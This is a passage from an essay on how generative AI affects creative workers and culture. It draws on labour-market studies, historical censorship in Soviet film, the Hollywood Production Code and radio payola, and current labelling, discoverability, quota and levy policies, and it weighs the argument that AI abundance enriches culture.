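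*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that over about two years, job posts for content writing fell at more than twice the rate of Upwork's posts overall, while those for video and animation grew by about a third relative to the marketplace. Projects involving AI had budgets about 52% higher than other projects in the same category and month. Both companies have an interest in finding that AI reorganises work rather than destroys it, and the comparison can't show what caused the changes. The study also doesn't follow individual workers, and a copywriter who has lost work writing blog posts may not be able to move into animation.

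In the best-designed study of pictures, Goldberg and Lam used a rule change at a stock-image marketplace. From December 2022 the marketplace let artists sell AI images if they labelled them, but it kept the ban in some of its markets, so the researchers could compare the two. According to the summary in Ryan Institute's *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (2026), total sales rose by 82% where AI images were allowed, but sales of images made without AI fell by 28%, and the number of artists selling such images fell by 29%. For every 100 images that customers bought before, they now bought about 72 made without AI and 110 made with it. Customers clearly gained, and the total number of active artists rose by 47%, but those who lost out were mostly artists already selling there.

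Sellers as a group did better in a natural experiment in China. After someone leaked an image generator that was especially good at anime, average prices for anime-style pictures on the country's leading platform for commissioned art fell by 64% compared with other genres. But orders more than doubled, and total revenue rose by more than half. The growth came mainly from cheap personal orders by people who had presumably never paid an illustrator before.

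*How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) surveyed 378 professionals, mostly in North America and Europe. Of these, 54% said AI had reduced their income, 43% said it had made no difference, and 61% reported disruption to their job or business. But 99% disliked generative AI, and the researchers recruited largely through artists' own networks, so people with a grievance were probably more likely to answer.

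At least one large study found that chatbots had no measurable effect on earnings or hours. In 2025 Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in eleven exposed occupations, including journalism and marketing, to official pay records, and ruled out average effects of more than about 1%. But the workers were employees with contracts, and the data ended in 2024. Employers may take years to adjust to chatbots, much longer than clients who hire freelancers on Upwork.

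### Translators

Translators had to compete with software long before illustrators did. Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after Google Translate became an app in 2010, and found that translator employment was weaker where more people used it. Yet OECD figures show that the number of language professionals in the United States almost tripled over about twenty years. The findings are compatible because there was far more to translate, and software did part of the additional work.

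The growth in translation jobs seems to be over. Translators' share of American jobs is now almost 20% below its peak, according to the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*. Many translators now do post-editing, correcting a machine's draft, usually for less money than translating from scratch. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) describes anecdotal reports of people leaving the trade because of this, though clients at the expensive end of the market still want good translators.

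### Novelists

Self-published novels offer the most direct measurement of dilution. In the sample that Chakrabarty and colleagues matched to Amazon's sales, the number of books selling in a quarter grew 19.2-fold between early 2023 and early 2026, while revenue grew 8.9-fold. This comparison exaggerates dilution because the sample contains only books published since January 2023, so it starts almost empty and by 2026 includes many older titles that are past their best weeks of sales.

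Their other comparison is fairer. It compares what books released in 2023 and 2025 earned from pre-orders and their first three months on sale. For novels with no detected AI text, average earnings fell in seven of eight genres. They rose by 35% in fantasy and horror, the genre that AI text reached latest and least. Novels without AI text also had a smaller lead in genres with many titles on Kindle Unlimited, where subscribers borrow from a shared catalogue.

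This is consistent with dilution, but the study can't rule out other causes, such as a change in what readers want. Some people did well from AI, though. Eight books with substantial AI text, published under one pen name, made $1.7 million in sales before Amazon's cut.

### The onions

The evidence is thinnest on the loss of junior jobs in which artists learn their trade. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Traditional Art Forms* (2025) gives the plausible example, without data, of a company that once employed several junior artists to draft storyboards and now needs only an art director with an image generator. But Ole Teutloff and co-authors sorted posts on a freelance platform into 116 kinds of skill and found that demand for novices fell even in fields where AI made workers more useful.

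*From Producing to Validating* (2026) argues that the loss compounds because, as rates fall, freelancers rely on AI to finish more jobs and so spend less time learning the skills that would let them charge more. Beginners can now get criticism from a chatbot at any hour, but research cited in the same paper suggests that freelancers don't trust AI as their main teacher. Whether the art directors of 2040 will have missed basic drawing practice can't be measured until then.

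### A forecast with two names

News reports often say that musicians stand to lose 24% of their income to AI by 2028, and makers of film and television 21%. The figures come from a December 2024 study by the consultancy PMP Strategy. CISAC, the international confederation of societies that collect royalties for authors and composers, paid for it. UNESCO's 2026 report on cultural policy gives the same percentages, so it appears to use the same forecast.

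CISAC's members want AI companies to pay for training data, so the forecast's assumptions are worth checking. It assumes that AI music will take about a fifth of streaming revenue in 2028. On Deezer, AI tracks had 1 to 3% of streams in 2026, and most of those streams were fraudulent. Deezer hides AI tracks, however, which may lower their share. The forecast also predates the new payout rules. Under the pool formula, if AI tracks had a fifth of streams, human musicians would lose a fifth of the money on a service that pays for AI tracks. On a service that excludes AI tracks from payouts, the pool would lose nothing, though individual musicians could still lose listeners.

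### Settlements, licences and union contracts

Some money is also going from AI companies to authors and publishers. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. That was about $3,000 a book for nearly half a million books, before lawyers' fees and, in many cases, a split with the publisher. The payment was for the piracy, and the same judge had ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, so the settlement doesn't oblige anybody to pay for training in future.

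Market dilution could change that. Another federal judge, Vince Chhabria, wrote in *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025) that flooding a market with competing works might defeat a fair-use defence, but that the writers suing Meta had brought no evidence of it. Chakrabarty and colleagues say their results bear on that question. Goldberg, quoted by Stanford Graduate School of Business, makes a similar point that the AI stock images seem to compete with the human work the models learned from. He and Lam still oppose a ban.

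Licences pay creators in advance. In 2024 HarperCollins offered some authors $2,500 each to let a technology company train AI on a book for three years. That is welcome income from an old title, but not enough to live on. In music, Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with Udio and Suno the next month. The agreements provide for licensed products, and how much a musician receives will depend on her contract with her label. Spotify and Universal have since agreed on a tool that lets fans pay to make AI covers and remixes. Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify plans Q1 2027 launch for AI covers and remixes tool* (2026) reports a likely price of $4 to $5 a month. The tool will suit musicians whose songs people already want to remix.

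The AI terms in union contracts mostly cover copies of particular people. Video-game performers in the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA approved a contract in July 2025 after nearly a year on strike. Employers must get a performer's consent before using a digital replica of her, and she can suspend that consent during a strike. These terms don't protect her against a synthetic voice that isn't modelled on a particular person. Most illustrators lack even the protection of a union contract, since only 12% of the artists in Jiang, Taylor and Agnew's survey belonged to a union.

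### Whether the models will run out of teachers

Translators have spent decades building translation memories, databases that pair each sentence with its translation so that nobody has to translate it twice. *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI* (2026) describes how such data helped to train the systems that now compete with them. If the competition drives translators out, later systems will have fewer good new translations to learn from. The same worry applies to songs and novels, because existing training data contains no slang or musical styles that people have yet to invent. MSI's *Is GenAI Content Creation Fair Use?* suggests that copyright payments could help by compensating the people whose work trained the models and by making AI images more expensive to produce.

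One reply is that people will go on making things without pay. Tens of millions of tracks on Spotify earned about three cents a month each, and people uploaded them anyway, though some were surely spam. Amateurs have always written most of the world's songs and poems. But few amateurs will translate a 600-page novel or spend two years on a documentary, so this reply is more convincing for some arts than for others.

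Musicians can also earn money by performing. Spotify reports that 74,000 artists sold concert tickets through its listings in one year, and AI-generated tracks don't reduce the number of seats in concert halls. Translators have no equivalent source of income. Patronage, whether from fans who pay a few dollars a month or from governments, usually requires an existing following.

Some argue that people will pay more for things made by people, which would help those who do most kinds of creative work. A study by the data company Luminate found listeners' interest in AI music falling, especially among the youngest, according to NPR's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026). One illustrator told Jiang, Taylor and Agnew that the spread of AI art had brought in more customers. But a premium for human work depends on buyers being able to tell which work is human, as *Creative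 Work in the Age of Generative AI* (Makridis, 2026) argues in discussing proof of origin. Amazon's shoppers can't tell, and honest artists now have to worry about being falsely accused of using AI. Another artist in Jiang, Taylor and Agnew's survey records the making of most pieces in case somebody asks for proof.

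## Central control of culture in the past, and cultural policy today

Governments and companies controlled culture long before AI. In the twentieth century, the Communist Party controlled Soviet literature and film, a cartel of studios policed the content of American films, and a few record companies chose most of the hits on American radio. Each lost much of that control. How they lost it helps in judging which safeguards would still work if AI systems made and selected most cultural works.

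### Soviet writers and film-makers

The Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee abolished the association of proletarian writers and ordered all writers who supported the government into a single union in its decree of April 1932, *Reconstruction of Literary and Artistic Organizations*. The Union of Soviet Writers decided which publishing house published each book, and it gave obedient members steady work, foreign delicacies and country houses. Writers outside it could not publish, as von Geldern writes in *The First Congress of Soviet Writers*. At the union's first congress, in 1934, Stalin's representative Andrei Zhdanov confirmed socialist realism as the official style. Art had to depict reality "in its revolutionary development", which in practice meant showing Soviet life as the party hoped it would become. The short-story writer Isaac Babel joked at the congress that he had invented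 a new genre, silence. He published little more, and the secret police shot him in 1940.

Central control also reduced how much culture was produced. In 1948 the party leadership ordered film studios to make only "masterpieces". Releases fell from 22 that year to nine in 1951, according to *Nelli Morozova on Censors, Censorship and the Soviet Film Famine, 1948-52* (Knight, 2018). *Ninotchka's mistake* (Bordwell, 2018) notes that Hollywood released more than 300 films in 1951, while Soviet cinemas had to run old Tarzan films. Scripts were one bottleneck. Studios commissioned 63 in 1947, and the ministry approved ten. Writers received most of their fee only if a script passed the censors, so few could afford to write for the screen.

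Some of the people who ran the system also softened it. Bordwell describes research by Maria Belodubrovskaya, who found that committees of directors reviewed one another's films and often defended them. Knight draws on the memoir of Nelli Morozova, an editor who enforced censorship at a Moscow studio, and argues that some officials tried to save films as much as to cut them. Others bypassed the system. Boris Pasternak gave *Doctor Zhivago* to an Italian publisher, who brought it out in 1957. Readers typed forbidden books with carbon paper and passed on the copies, and music fans copied banned records onto old X-ray film.

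Soviet film output recovered to 30 releases in 1953, the year Stalin died, but the state censored print until June 1990. A press law passed that month banned censorship and gave individuals and private groups the right to publish, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *New Soviet Press Law*. People had evaded the censors for decades to circulate forbidden works, but censorship ended only when the state abolished it. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 1990* warned that publications still had to register with the government.

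### The Hollywood studios

In Hollywood, control came from companies. In the 1930s and 1940s, five of them, including Paramount and Warner Bros., made films, distributed them and owned cinemas. They had a stake in only about 17% of American cinemas, but these included roughly 70% of the big-city cinemas that showed new films first.

The American film industry adopted the Production Code in 1930 and enforced it from 1934, partly to head off government censorship and a Catholic boycott. The enforcement office, run by Joseph Breen, read scripts before filming and inspected the finished films. The studios agreed not to release a film without the office's seal. The Code barred films from showing criminals profiting from their crimes, making adultery look attractive, or depicting romance between black and white characters.

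Film-makers learned to get round the Code. In *Notorious* (1946), Alfred Hitchcock got a kiss of more than two minutes past the censors by having the couple repeatedly break off to talk. Critics sometimes credit the Code with making Hollywood's writers subtler, and many admired films date from those years. But writers could not show an interracial marriage, however subtly. Nobody can count the films that writers never proposed because they knew the rules, so the Code's full effect is unknown.

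Courts, competitors and audiences brought the system down over twenty years. In 1948 the Supreme Court ruled against the studios in an antitrust case, which forced them to sell their cinemas. In 1952 it held that the First Amendment protects films, reversing a 1915 decision. Meanwhile families bought televisions, and weekly cinema attendance roughly halved in the decade after 1946. In 1953 United Artists released the comedy *The Moon Is Blue* without a seal, after Breen's office objected to its light treatment of seduction, and the film made money. The industry replaced the Code with age ratings in 1968.

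### Record companies and radio

For popular music, unlike the other two cases, researchers have measured whether control by a few companies makes culture less varied. In *Cycles in Symbol Production*, Peterson and Berger (1975) examined American hits from 1948 to 1973. They measured concentration by the four biggest record companies' share of top-ten hits, which was roughly three-quarters in the early 1950s, about a quarter in 1962 and back above half by 1973. They compared this share with signs of variety, such as how many different songs and new performers reached the charts and what the lyrics were about.

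Hit songs were more varied when many companies competed than when a few dominated. The market changed before the music did, which suggests that competition produced the variety. Long periods of slowly growing concentration ended in short bursts of competition.

The burst of the 1950s was due in large part to television. National advertisers and big stars left the radio networks for it, and local stations filled the empty hours cheaply by playing records. These stations gave an audience to small labels such as Chess in Chicago and Sun in Memphis, which were recording the rhythm and blues and early rock and roll that the big companies had mostly ignored.

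Later data fitted the theory less well. Robert Burnett and Paul Lopes repeated the analysis for the 1980s and found that a handful of companies had regained most of the hits without the expected loss of variety. In *Concentration and Diversity Revisited*, Dowd (2004) analysed the years from 1940 to 1990 and found support for a rival to Peterson and Berger's account, in which concentration does less harm if large companies decentralise production. By the 1980s a big record company typically owned several labels, used independent producers and let them compete.

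All of these studies cover one industry in one country, and they rely on charts, so they provide little evidence about music with small audiences. Still, they suggest that the number of people who can independently decide to back a song matters more than the number of companies. Judging AI by market shares could therefore be misleading. A hundred independent labels that all use the same song generator would look highly competitive, yet their songs could be more alike than those of one large company with forty independent-minded producers.

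Small labels also paid disc jockeys and stations to play their records, usually in secret, a practice known as payola. Chess Records gave the disc jockey Alan Freed a share of the songwriting credit for Chuck Berry's "Maybellene", and the royalties gave him a reason to play the song. After hearings in Congress, a 1960 law required stations to announce such payments. The economist Ronald Coase later argued that established companies had opposed payola largely because it helped newcomers to compete with them. Payola continued despite the law, and in 2005 Sony BMG paid $10 million to settle New York's accusations that it had bribed stations with trips and prizes.

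### What would limit control by AI

The Soviet and Hollywood systems depended on writers, actors, directors and editors who often wanted something that their employers didn't. A ministry with a film generator would need far fewer of them. It could have filled the cinemas of 1951 with 300 approved films, and a filter would have done Morozova's job without her sympathies. Cinemagoers could tell there was a film famine when they were shown Tarzan, but they would be less likely to notice a problem if there were plenty of bland films.

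AI generators also help people working outside official control. A dissident with a laptop can now make a film that once required a studio, and copying the file costs nothing. Evading censorship would therefore depend less on getting a line past a censor and more on getting finished work to an audience, which would give more power to whoever runs the feeds.

Audiences left Hollywood films for television, and big-label crooners for rock and roll, because the alternatives were different. Switching between AI assistants offers less choice, since models from different companies named the same tree in Parikh's tests. But newcomers who want to offer something different now face lower costs, because a new AI service can start from a downloadable model, while a 1950s record label needed a studio, a pressing plant and a distributor.

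Courts and legislatures may be the strongest limit on AI companies, which have offices and assets that the law can reach, but antitrust law seems harder to apply to similarities between models. The antitrust case against the film studios rested on contracts and on agreements to fix ticket prices. Models can converge on the same metaphors because they learned from similar text, perhaps without any agreement between their makers. A judge could force a studio to sell its cinemas, but it is harder to imagine a court order that would make two models use different imagery.

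AI's influence on culture differs from past central control in two other ways. It can be harder to oppose, because an AI-made culture can drift in a direction that nobody chose. Zhdanov and Breen knew what they wanted, so people could argue with them, mock them or outlive them. But AI's influence is also less coercive, because no AI company has the powers of the Writers' Union, and novelists do not go to prison for working without AI.

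### Labels

Current policy targets much the same points as the old limits did. Labelling rules, like the payola law, are meant to inform audiences of something they can't see for themselves.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required that people be told when they are talking to a chatbot, and that publishers label deepfakes and AI-written text on matters of public interest, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). Since the same date, companies that make AI generators have also had to mark their output in a way software can read. Generators already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), so the marking rule has applied to all generators for only a few days. Fines can reach €15 million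 or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Luxembourg's business federation, FEDIL.

Most of the culture in dispute falls outside the duty to show people a label. The Act treats content as a deepfake only if it resembles real people, places or events and looks authentic. A song by an invented singer needs the hidden mark but probably no visible label, and an AI-written romance on Amazon needs no label because it is not a text on a matter of public interest. If an artistic or satirical work contains a deepfake, the maker can disclose it without spoiling the work, for example in the credits. According to Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and takes editorial responsibility for it.

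The voluntary code that Munch describes sets out how companies can comply with the law. The European Commission (2026) lists 266 signatories as of 18 November, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Suno, Udio, Midjourney and ByteDance have not signed, although they make some of the most popular generators of music, pictures and video. They must still follow the law if they offer their services in the EU, but they will have to show their compliance in some other way.

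China has gone further, and its rules have been in force longer. Since 1 September 2025, every AI-generated file has had to carry hidden data about its origin, and anything that might confuse the public has also needed a visible label. Users must declare AI material when they post it, and platforms must check for undeclared material. Xinhua's *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026) describes Wang Hao, a guesthouse owner who posted an unlabelled AI video of himself with a new Maybach the month before the rules began. People congratulated him, and then old friends called to ask for loans. Xinhua is a state news agency, so it has a strong incentive to present the rules as a success.

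The Oxford China Policy Lab's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026) describes problems in the first ten months of the labelling rules. A screenshot or a change of file format can remove the hidden data, and sellers on the shopping site Taobao offer to remove visible watermarks. ByteDance's image service Dreamina gave paying customers pictures without a watermark, which the rules allow under certain conditions. TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026) reports that in April 2026 regulators penalised Dreamina, the video editor CapCut and the app Maoxiang for failing to label content properly. In June, the lab's researchers still found many unlabelled AI videos.

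Detecting AI-made content is the weak point. OCPL cites commercial detectors that scored 91% on fully AI-made images but only 55% on real photographs that AI had partly altered. Detectors also flag work made without AI. The social network Rednote receives over 9 million posts a day. If people made 8 million of those without AI, a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of them would mislabel 80,000 posts a day. Some Chinese digital artists now livestream themselves drawing to prove that they are human.

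This is a strong objection to punishing people on the basis of a detector's result, but a weaker one to labelling. Marks that a generator inserts involve no guessing, and they will identify content from the many people who have no reason to remove them, but they are no use against somebody who wants to deceive. OCPL's evidence also concerns whether companies and users comply, and it can't show whether the labels have changed what people watch.

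### Ranking

Since August 2023, the EU's Digital Services Act has required the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each feed that doesn't rely on profiling, meaning on data about the individual user. China has had a similar rule since March 2022. Few people change their default settings, which limits the effect of both rules. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make the choice easier to find on Facebook and Instagram and to stop the apps from automatically switching back to the profiled feed.

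A feed without profiling isn't necessarily better for variety. The law doesn't require a chronological feed, so a platform could comply by showing everyone the most popular posts. In the Music Lab experiment, listing songs by popularity made the hits bigger and more arbitrary. The right to such a feed is probably more useful to people who dislike being profiled than it is as cultural policy.

Canada and Quebec have tried to influence ranking directly through rules on discoverability, which is how likely people are to come across a work without looking for it. Canada's Online Streaming Act of 2023 brought services such as Netflix and Spotify under the country's broadcasting regulator and requires them to promote Canadian programmes, including French-language and Indigenous ones. The regulator can ask for a result but cannot order a company to use a particular algorithm. Quebec's own law, adopted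 in December 2025, covers streaming services and the menus of smart televisions, and lets the government set requirements for French-language works through later regulations. There is not yet good evidence that either law has led people to listen to or watch more local work.

Critics say that such laws put the state in charge of taste. The Soviet case shows what that can mean, but the resemblance is limited. Quebec wants more French songs on the home page but has not banned any others, and listeners can skip the French ones. The more reasonable worry is that a later government could use the regulator's staff and legal powers to demand more prominence for patriotic songs. In China, the campaigns against unlabelled AI content also punish people for spreading what the authorities regard as fake news. The risk of such misuse is much lower when the law sets a broad category and listeners choose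 the works than when officials pick the titles.

### Quotas, levies and artists' incomes

Quotas are the older way to give local work an audience. Since 1996, French law has required radio stations to play a minimum share of songs in French, 40% for most stations. The quota was meant to support a lively French music scene, but many stations met it by repeating a few hits. In 2016 parliament therefore changed the rule so that repeats of a station's ten most-played French songs stopped counting once they made up more than half of its French plays.

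A quota also needs a definition of what counts. On Canadian radio, a song normally has to meet two of four conditions, which cover who wrote the music, who wrote the words, who performs and where the performance took place. In 1991 most of the songs on a new album by Bryan Adams, who is Canadian, failed the test because he had written them with a British producer. The regulator changed the rule after a public row. A rule about nationality doesn't favour people over song generators unless the regulator adds that requirement. Canada's regulator added one for television in November 2025, when it decided that people must hold the key creative jobs on a Canadian programme.

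It is hard to show that quotas work, because countries that adopt them usually also subsidise the same industry. South Korea provides a partial test, because in 2006 it cut the number of days a year on which cinemas had to show Korean films from 146 to 73. Korean films' share of the audience fell for a few years and then returned to around half, and *Parasite* won the Oscar for best picture in 2020. So an already strong industry can manage with a smaller quota, but this doesn't show whether Korean cinema would have grown strong without a quota.

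Levies raise money for local culture instead of reserving space for it. France takes about 11% of the price of every cinema ticket and spends the money on new films, so a Hollywood hit helps to pay for French films. In 2024 Canada's regulator ordered large foreign streaming services to pay 5% of their Canadian revenue into funds for local production. Amazon, Apple and Spotify challenged the order in court, and the court paused their payments that December. Supporters of the French model would like to extend it to AI services, so that companies that profit from generated work would help pay for human work.

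The best evidence on the effects of cultural policy comes from Ireland, because the government chose which artists to fund by lottery. From 2022 it paid 2,000 artists €325 a week for three years and compared them with applicants who had missed out. Those who received the money spent several more hours a week on their art and reported less anxiety and depression. An official evaluation put the benefits at €1.39 for every euro spent, but much of that is the monetary value it assigned to the artists' well-being. The government has decided to keep the scheme. It can provide an income to only a small minority of artists and doesn't bring them an audience, but it does protect the time in which people learn their craft.

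### Likenesses and children

Some laws protect people against AI imitation. Tennessee has protected voices against AI copying since July 2024. Since May 2026, a US federal law has required platforms to remove intimate images, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. An EU ban on AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent, or that produce child sexual abuse material, took full effect on 2 December 2026.

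Lawmakers drew the ban narrowly to spare artists. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) covers realistic depictions of identifiable people but not cartoonish ones. It applies to a general-purpose generator only if such images are a foreseeable and repeatable result and the company lacks reasonable safeguards. None of these laws protects a style, so they don't help an illustrator whose style a model can reproduce.

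Australia has barred under-16s from holding accounts on the main social media platforms since 10 December 2025, and the platforms removed about 4.7 million accounts in the first weeks. That figure does not show how many teenagers stopped using the platforms, because many will have opened new accounts or borrowed a parent's. The law also does not affect toddlers, who have no accounts and usually watch videos, such as the one of a horse hatching from an egg, on a parent's phone.

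California has regulated companion chatbots since January 2026. At least every three hours, operators must remind users they know are minors that they are talking to software and should take a break. Operators must also have a procedure for users who mention suicide. The reminder is easy to provide but may do little, since most users already know they are talking to a machine.

### UNESCO and the charge of protectionism

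American film and technology companies regard many of these measures as protectionism, with some justification. A quota for Canadian songs helps Canadian songwriters at the expense of others whom listeners may prefer, and those who benefit lobby to keep it. A quota can also protect dull work from competition.

The main international agreement on cultural policy is UNESCO's Convention on the Protection and Promotion of the Diversity of Cultural Expressions, adopted in 2005 by 148 votes to 2, with the United States and Israel against. Under the convention, films, books and songs are more than goods for sale, and states may therefore support their own. The convention has no means of enforcement, and it doesn't alter obligations under other treaties, so a country that has promised free trade in films can't use it to justify breaking that promise. More than 150 states and the EU have joined. The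 United States never did, and it is due to leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026.

UNESCO's work on AI consists mostly of advice. In 2021 its member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI that includes a chapter on culture. An expert group on AI and culture reported to a conference of culture ministers in Barcelona in 2025. Parties to the 2005 convention have also discussed adding a protocol on the digital environment.

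Such a protocol would have to settle whether fully generated works count as cultural expressions, a question the convention's drafters had no reason to consider. The convention defines cultural expressions as those that result from the creativity of "individuals, groups and societies". A song written by Telisha Jones with vocals generated by Suno clearly qualifies. A government that wanted to exclude fully generated songs from its quotas could argue that they don't qualify, and a company that sells them could reply that the model was trained entirely on work that a society created.

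## The case that AI abundance enriches culture

There is a serious argument that abundance makes a culture richer, even if most of the new work is poor. Supporters of quotas and levies assume that large amounts of cheaply made work can damage a culture.

The economist Tyler Cowen defended commercial culture in *In Praise of Commercial Culture* (1998), long before generative AI. He argued that markets free artists from depending on a single patron, and that a rich society can support unusual tastes as well as popular ones. He also argued that cheaper materials and new technology, such as factory-made paints and the electric guitar, let more people make art. In his view, people often think culture is declining because they compare all of this year's work with the best work of the past, having forgotten the rest. In *Creative Destruction* (2002) he added that trade makes countries more alike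 while giving people in each country more to choose from.

Cowen defended markets in which artists earn money, and he thought the money gave them independence. His argument therefore supports cheap tools more clearly than it supports cheap finished works, which may lower artists' incomes.

The case for AI abundance has four premises:

1. Cheaper making brings in more makers.
2. More attempts produce more good works, because nobody can predict which attempts will be good.
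3. Machines discover new forms that people then learn.
4. Search and recommendation let people find the good works among the rest.

### Who can now make things

The country singer Randy Travis lost most of his ability to sing after a stroke in 2013. In 2024 he released a new song, "Where That Came From". Another singer recorded the vocal, and software trained on Travis's old recordings converted it into his voice.

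AI also lets people make more on a small budget. One maker spent about $65 on image and video generation for a paper cut-out video for "I'm Upping My P(doom)", according to Guadamuz.

AI also lets people reach audiences who don't speak their language. Publishers translate only a small fraction of the world's novels, so most Estonian crime writers, for example, would not be translated at all without AI. YouTube can dub videos automatically, and it reported in 2025 that creators who added audio in several languages got an average of over a quarter of their watch time from the added languages. But some of those tracks were dubbed by people, and creators with foreign fans were probably more likely to add other languages.

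Books provide the best count of new work. The economists Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) found in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* that the number of new ebooks on Amazon rose from about 100,000 a month in 2022 to over 300,000 in late 2025. In the eight narrow categories where they followed individual authors, AI text appeared in more than 40% of releases by authors who debuted after 2022 and about 10% of those by earlier authors.

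But more books don't always mean more people are writing them. Chakrabarty and colleagues mention an author known as Coral Hart, who reportedly released more than 200 romance novels under 21 pen names in one year. The novels sold roughly 50,000 copies in total, or about 250 each.

### A lottery with more tickets

In *Digital Renaissance* (2018), Waldfogel studied an earlier fall in costs, when digital tools made music, films and books cheap to produce and distribute. The number of new recordings tripled between 2000 and 2008, and he found no sign that their quality had fallen. Many people had expected good new music to dry up after file-sharing cut record companies' revenue. Independent labels and films took a growing share of the successes, and many self-published books became bestsellers. Andy Weir, for example, put *The Martian* on his own website and then sold it for 99 cents on Kindle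 before a publisher bought it.

Waldfogel's explanation is that nobody can reliably predict which works people will love. Suppose writers finish 1,000 manuscripts a year, of which readers would love 10, and publishers can afford to print 100. If publishers could spot the 10, they would already be printing them, and printing more books would add none that readers love. If publishers choose blindly, each extra book has a 1 in 100 chance of being one that readers love.

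| What changes | Loved books before | Loved books after |
|---|---|---|
| Publishers spot the best, and 200 more books appear | 10 | 10 |
| Publishers choose blindly, and 200 more books appear | 1 | 3 |
| The 200 extra books are AI-made, with a fifth of the usual chance | 1 | 1.4 |
| The same, but with 1,000 extra AI-made books | 1 | 3 |

Publishers are better than chance at predicting which works will succeed, but far from perfect. Luis Aguiar and Waldfogel estimated in 2018 that the tripling of new music benefited listeners nearly 20 times as much as the better-known advantage of digital shops, their ability to stock obscure titles.

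The last two rows show why the result for digital music may not carry over to AI. Cheap recording software let people make more songs but didn't write the songs, whereas a language model also affects the quality of each work. Reimers and Waldfogel point out that if AI books are poor on average and much alike, publishing more of them won't produce a great one.

### New books since ChatGPT

To see how AI has affected the quality of books, Reimers and Waldfogel sampled over 330,000 of the 10 million ebooks that Amazon released between 2020 and 2025. They measured a book's quality by how many readers had rated it, adjusted for its age, and ran an AI detector on previews of about 48,000 of the books. Books with AI text got 61% fewer ratings than other books from the same category and month, so average quality fell. But there were so many more books that the 300th most popular release in a category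 each month was more popular than the 300th used to be. The top 200 were no better than before.

Reimers and Waldfogel then estimated consumer surplus, the value that readers get from books beyond what they pay. Books with AI text raised it by 0.4% in 2023, 3.3% in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025. The gain is small for a tripling of output. In the January draft of their paper, Reimers and Waldfogel had calculated that AI could eventually raise surplus by much more, a quarter to a half.

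*How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a summary by NBER, the American research institute that issued the paper, gives another calculation from before the revision. If average quality had fallen as it did in the AI era but the number of books had stayed the same, surplus would have fallen by 13%. Because there were more books, it rose by about 5% instead.

The quality of AI books seems to be improving. In the categories where Reimers and Waldfogel followed authors, books with AI text got 89% fewer ratings than others in 2023 and 78% fewer in 2025. Most of the gap arose because less popular authors adopted AI more readily. Just over a third of it remained when Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author. The newest books in the study are from 2025, and models have improved since.

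Skilled people may gain less from AI than beginners. Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*, found in an experiment with professional illustrators that AI sped up the early stages of a picture but made further effort less rewarding. Many of the illustrators settled for a worse picture and saved the time.

### More books or more of the same book

Experiments have found that people who share an AI model produce more similar work, so a thousand extra works may be worth only as much as a far smaller number of independent ones. Reimers and Waldfogel's estimate of the gain to readers in 2025 depends on how similar readers find the books. It falls from 7.2% to 3.2% if readers see books as close substitutes for one another, and rises to 9.8% if they see them as more distinct. In their model, every added book benefits readers at least slightly, even a near-copy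 of an existing one.

Chakrabarty and colleagues looked for repetition by searching novels for phrases of at least five words that appear in no more than five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in a huge snapshot of the web. Such phrases covered 45% of the text in the 50 top-selling novels with substantial AI text, compared with 38% in the 50 top sellers with no AI text and 19% in award-winning fiction. One phrase from the novels with substantial AI text was "The question circled his mind like a vulture". The measure can't show that a model copied any particular book.

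One reply is that self-published bestsellers were repetitive before AI, and that genre readers come back for familiar things. A romance reader who wants another enemies-to-lovers novel is better off if there is another good one to read. This is a fair defence of each reader's choice, but it doesn't show that culture as a whole has become more varied.

### Whether readers gain what writers lose

Consumer surplus counts only the benefit to readers. A reader who switches from a novelist's book to a cheaper AI book of the same quality gains the difference in price, and the novelist loses a sale. Part of the 7.2% may be a transfer of this kind, since the study's books with AI text cost $7.93 on average and the others $16.53.

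Reimers and Waldfogel reply that AI has not displaced earlier authors. Those who were publishing before chatbots have released more books since 2023, and the number and popularity of books without AI text have held steady. However, novels without AI text earned less each in most of the genres Chakrabarty and colleagues studied. Both findings can be true, because authors can keep writing for years while earning less from each book. Steady output up to 2025 is therefore good for readers now, but it is weak evidence of how many people will take up writing in 2035.

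### Go after AlphaGo

The sudden improvement of professional Go players after AlphaGo is the main evidence that people can learn new forms from machines. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) measured this improvement across 5.8 million moves. *Computers and chess masters* reports that decision quality rose by about two percentage points in the two years after a free Go engine came out in early 2017, and that young players gained most. It also describes a natural experiment in South Korea, where players who had no access to the engine during army service did not improve significantly, while players with access did.

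According to 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), the world's top Go player, Shin Jin-seo, trains with AI for more than ten hours a day. His moves match the engine's suggestions 37.5% of the time, compared with an average of 28.5%. Segye Ilbo's *AI 넘은 申의 한 수* (2026) reports that in July 2026 he beat the engine KataGo two games to one after receiving a two-stone handicap.

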